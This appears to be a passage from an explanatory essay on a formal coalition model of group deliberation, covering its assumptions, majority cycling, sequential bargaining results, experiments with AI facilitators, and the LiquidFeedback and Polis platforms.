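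In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. This resembles approval in the coalition model, where agents support proposals that may be far from their ideal points. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* cites an objection by Volpe (2025) that Habermas himself never made consensus a goal to steer deliberation towards, so a system that optimises for it may work against people's autonomy in discussion.

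More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money among charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 whether they had no AI facilitator or either of two kinds, and they felt about equally heard. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested a chatbot before the discussion, in a randomised experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups. When participants first used the chatbot to think through their own views, their discussions scored modestly higher on a standard measure of quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with groups that did not reflect beforehand and 0.27 compared with groups that reflected unaided. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed, although the chatbot had proposed no compromise.

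## What kind of agreement the model describes

Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon make no empirical claims about how real groups negotiate. They offer their model as a foundation for studying systems that help communities govern themselves. Applying the theorems to such a community means accepting five further claims:

1. People's views are positions in a space, and people approve whatever is closer to them than the status quo.
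2. They want to be in the largest coalition they can.
3. They report truthfully what they approve.
4. Somebody can formulate the compromises.
5. The proposal with the most approvers is the right one to look for.

### Positions in a space

The proof that compromises eventually end uses only the sizes of coalitions, so it holds whatever people's reasons for approving a proposal. The guarantees of success, however, depend on the geometry of the proposal space.

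In Euclidean space, an agent who approves a change also approves every smaller change in the same direction. This is plausible for a tax rate but not for a bridge, because few people who want a bridge would accept half of one. One could leave half-built bridges out of X, but then the theorem for the plane would no longer apply.

The model gives every yes-or-no issue the same weight, so an agent at 110 approves 111 even if a real person in her position would find the one unwanted change intolerable. Modelling such a person would require a different distance measure. Elkind and her co-authors leave open which other spaces allow deliberation to succeed, and how many proposals a space must contain.

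### Wanting the largest coalition, and being honest about it

The theorem for the plane relies on agents accepting any improvement on the status quo, however slight. People who care more about the proposal than about the size of their coalition would undermine the theorem, but the model leaves them out. Suppose each agent accepted a proposal only if it was at most half as far from her ideal point as the status quo. Agent v1, whose ideal point is (−3, 3), would then reject p at (0, 3), because it is 3 away from her ideal point and her limit is 2.12. No agent would accept the short steps from the status quo that the proof uses.

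Once people care how close a proposal is to their ideal point, they also have a reason to bargain strategically. Suppose there are only two agents, v1 and v3, with ideal points (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and a mediator suggests the average of their proposals, as in the simulations by Briman and colleagues. If each supports her own ideal point, the mediator suggests (0, 3), which is 3 away from both. If v1 supports (−5, 3) instead, the mediator suggests (−1, 3), which is only 2 away from v1. Agent v3 still approves, because it is 4 away from her and the status quo is 4.24 away. Agent v1 has not lied about what she approves, because she prefers (−5, 3) to the status quo.

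The creators of LiquidFeedback have a similar worry about real platforms. In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (2025), Behrens, Kistner and colleagues hypothesise that showing participants a summary of everyone's views can, under certain conditions, encourage them to submit extreme proposals. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon leave strategic behaviour to future work in game theory.

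### Who writes the proposals

Anyone in the model may suggest a proposal, and people without the time or skill to write one can still choose which coalition to join. In the 2021 draft, Elkind and colleagues present this as a matter of equality in deciding what to vote on. But whoever writes the proposal has some power over the result. In the six-agent example where any point in the plane can be proposed, v1 to v5 all approve both (−1, 2) and (−0.5, 1). Agent v1 is closer to the first point and v3 to the second. Either proposal makes the deliberation a success, so the outcome may depend on which of the two agents proposes first.

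Proposals matter even more if some people start out supporting the status quo, which Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon hope a later model will allow. Seeing a coalition form may not persuade these people to join it. If v1 to v4 have gathered at (0, 3) and v5 still supports the status quo, she has no reason to move, because she is 5 away from their proposal and 4 away from the status quo. Somebody has to think of (−0.5, 1) and offer it to her. The hardness results show that finding such a proposal can be difficult even for an adviser who knows everyone's position.

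### Counting heads

Approval shows whether a person gains from a proposal but not how much. For each proposal, the table gives the total distance from all six ideal points, so a lower total means the group as a whole is closer to what it wants.

| Proposal | Approvers | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0, 0) | – | 26.5 |
| (−0.05, 0.1) | 5 | 26.2 |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | 22.7 |
| (0, 3) | 4 | 22.3 |

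When the whole plane is available, a deliberation that ends at (−0.05, 0.1) counts as a success and one that ends at (0, 3) counts as a failure, even though the group's total improvement is about 14 times as large at (0, 3).

Minimising total distance has drawbacks too. It assumes that one unit of distance matters equally to every agent, and it can leave most agents worse off. Suppose five agents have ideal points 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. The package 111 has the lowest total distance, 6, compared with 9 for the status quo, but the first three agents each want only one of its three changes and prefer the status quo. The single change 100 has a total distance of 8 and three approvers. If a proposal must later win a majority vote against the status quo, counting approvers is more useful than minimising total distance.

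Neither measure protects the agents left behind. If the other five agents unite around (−1, 2), v6 ends up alone, and adopting their proposal would put her 5.4 away from the outcome instead of 4. She cannot reopen the deal or ask for something in return.

The coalition discipline that Briman and colleagues simulated gives dissenters some protection. Its strictest form requires the whole coalition's approval, so in the six-agent example, v6 could stop v3 and v4 from leaving for p. But a compromise that needs everyone's approval is a merge, which these two coalitions cannot make, so the group would remain split three against three.

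### What happens in the next round

If a community adopts the winning proposal, that proposal becomes the new status quo, and someone may want to change it again. Suppose three agents have ideal points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), every point of the plane is available, and the status quo is (3, 2). The table shows each agent's distance from the status quo before and after three rounds of deliberation.

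| Change | Agent at (0, 0) | Agent at (6, 0) | Agent at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) to (3, 0) | 3.61 → 3 | 3.61 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| (3, 0) to (1.5, 2) | 3 → 2.5 | 3 → 4.92 | 5 → 3.35 |
| (1.5, 2) to (3, 2) | 2.5 → 3.61 | 4.92 → 3.61 | 3.35 → 3 |

Two of the three agents gain in each round, and after three rounds the group is back where it began. Each round is a success by the model's definition. The status quo is always inside the triangle formed by the three ideal points or on its edge, so any change moves it further from at least one agent's ideal point, and at most two agents can approve any proposal.

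This example does not contradict the theorems. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon fix one status quo and claim nothing about later rounds.

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that majorities can cycle like this. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when no majority would move away from a status quo. With an odd number of agents who all have different ideal points, one ideal point must be at the status quo, and the others must form pairs that lie in opposite directions from it. Otherwise some line through the status quo has more than half of the agents on one side, and they would all approve a small step in their direction. Three agents can meet Plott's condition only if their ideal points lie on a line. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the result to a continuous distribution of voters, who must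 balance in the same way in every direction.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that when no such point exists and preferences are based on ordinary distance, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A person who controls the order of votes could therefore steer the group to any point. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he showed that the same holds for almost any two points under a much wider range of preferences.

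Successful deliberations cannot take the three agents that far. If the status quo is outside their triangle, all three approve a small step towards the triangle. A successful deliberation must then end at a proposal that all three approve, which is closer to each of them than the status quo. The status quo can still cycle near the triangle, but it cannot keep moving further away. Ordinary majority voting has a similar but weaker tendency. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it, and concluded that plausible sequences of votes will probably end in the central area.

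The cycle disappears if all the agents' ideal points lie on one line and each change needs a majority. With an odd number of agents, a majority approves a change only if it brings the status quo closer to the middle agent's ideal point, so the group cannot return to a position it has left.

### Deliberation that changes minds

Discussion may help to arrange people's views along a line. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes deliberation as a process in which citizens learn, exchange reasons and revise their views, but the coalition model leaves out such revision.

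List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied thirteen issues from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people spends a weekend discussing policy in small groups and questioning experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences fitted a single left-to-right order of the options, so that each person liked options less the further they were from her favourite. For example, people discussing energy might come to agree that coal, natural gas and wind range from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, but still disagree about which is best.

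This share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It did not rise on three issues that had already received much public attention, including the future of the British monarchy. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. So people moved towards a common view of what they disagreed about. In the coalition model, this would be like moving from the plane to a line, where coalitions can succeed simply by following one another.

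In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), Rafiee Rad and Roy found through computer simulations that when participants strongly favour their own opinions, deliberation tends to create incoherent group preferences, such as majority cycles, instead of removing them.

### Bargaining in twos and threes

In another group of models, people's opinions are also fixed, as in Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon, but the goal is to minimise total distance. Goel and Lee (2016) show in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* that a series of three-person discussions gets very close to the minimum on lines, grids and trees, even if participants act strategically. They also prove that two-person discussions cannot do this under some natural conditions. In a group of three, two people can outvote an extreme view held by the third, while a pair has no way to discount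 one.

Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, improved pairwise bargaining by adding a fallback. Two randomly chosen people bargain, and if they cannot agree, the previous pair's outcome stands. The expected total distance then approaches at most 1.208 times the minimum. This result applies to yes-or-no issues, where each pair's bargain follows the majority among their two positions and the fallback on every issue. Truthful reporting is also an equilibrium, so nobody gains by misreporting her ideal point if the others are honest.

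A group can reduce total distance one issue at a time, so it is enough for two people to deliberate at a time. But people approve or reject a package as a whole, so finding the most-approved one can require a deal among exponentially many coalitions.

Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, added a tendency for people to shift towards the current outcome before they bargain. When positions lie on a line, the outcome may keep moving from round to round, but its long-run distribution does not depend on where it started. A stronger pull towards the current outcome slows the process and makes the eventual outcomes steadier.

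Recent work combines small discussions with a vote and measures the result by distortion, the worst possible ratio between the winner's total distance from the voters and that of the best option. Without discussion, no deterministic voting rule based on rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, reduced it to 2.78 by having groups of three choose between two options at a time. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, achieved 3 by having voters who disagree deliberate in pairs, using a rule based only on head-to-head contests. Without discussion, rules of that kind cannot guarantee less than 3.11. Both papers assume that a group picks the option with the smaller total distance for its members, so people with strong preferences can persuade those with weak ones, whereas approval does not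 record how strong a preference is.

### LiquidFeedback and Polis

Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon suggest adding an AI bot to LiquidFeedback or Polis that would propose compromises to participants.

Of the two platforms, LiquidFeedback matches the model more closely. A participant submits a draft proposal, called an initiative, and others can support it or submit competing initiatives on the same issue. Supporters can also suggest changes, which the initiative's authors may accept or ignore. Initiatives with enough support go to a vote, in which participants rank them against each other and the status quo.

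But participants can support several competing initiatives at once, so the initiatives' supporters do not form separate coalitions. Participants can also delegate their votes, which gives some more weight than others. In the final ranking, v1 and v3 can express their different preferences between (−1, 2) and (−0.5, 1), and v6 can vote against both.

Participants in Polis submit short statements and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", but they cannot reply to statements or join coalitions. The software then uses k-means clustering to group people who voted alike, and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across all of them. Behrens and colleagues include similar methods among the examples in their warning about extreme proposals.

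A statement on Polis can be a complaint or a claim about facts, so an "agree" vote need not mean that someone prefers it to the status quo. The process also doesn't have to end with one proposal. Organisers can use a Polis conversation to see where a compromise might lie, but somebody still has to turn that compromise into a proposal and ask people whether they prefer it to the status quo.
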